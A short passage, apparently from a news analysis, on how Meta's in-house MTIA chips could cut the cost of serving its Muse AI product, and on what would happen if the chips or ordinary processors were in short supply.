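The 2026 MTIA chips could still help Muse indirectly. If they take over more of the work of choosing posts and advertisements, Meta can move some of its GPUs to Muse. Li said that in-house chips give Meta "supply chain leverage". Nvidia may already be more willing to lower its prices because it could lose orders.

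Muse can benefit directly only once Meta has installed the 2027 chips in large numbers. Meta could then afford a more generous free tier, or offer Muse Wonder to people who don't pay. The savings would matter most if Muse grew to hundreds of millions of users, because a small saving on each task would add up to billions of dollars. MTIA 500 is due at the end of 2027, so it can do little for Muse before 2028.

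If both chips were late, Meta could keep running Muse on GPUs, at a higher cost. A shortage of ordinary processors would be harder to work around, because new users wouldn't get a virtual machine without them.
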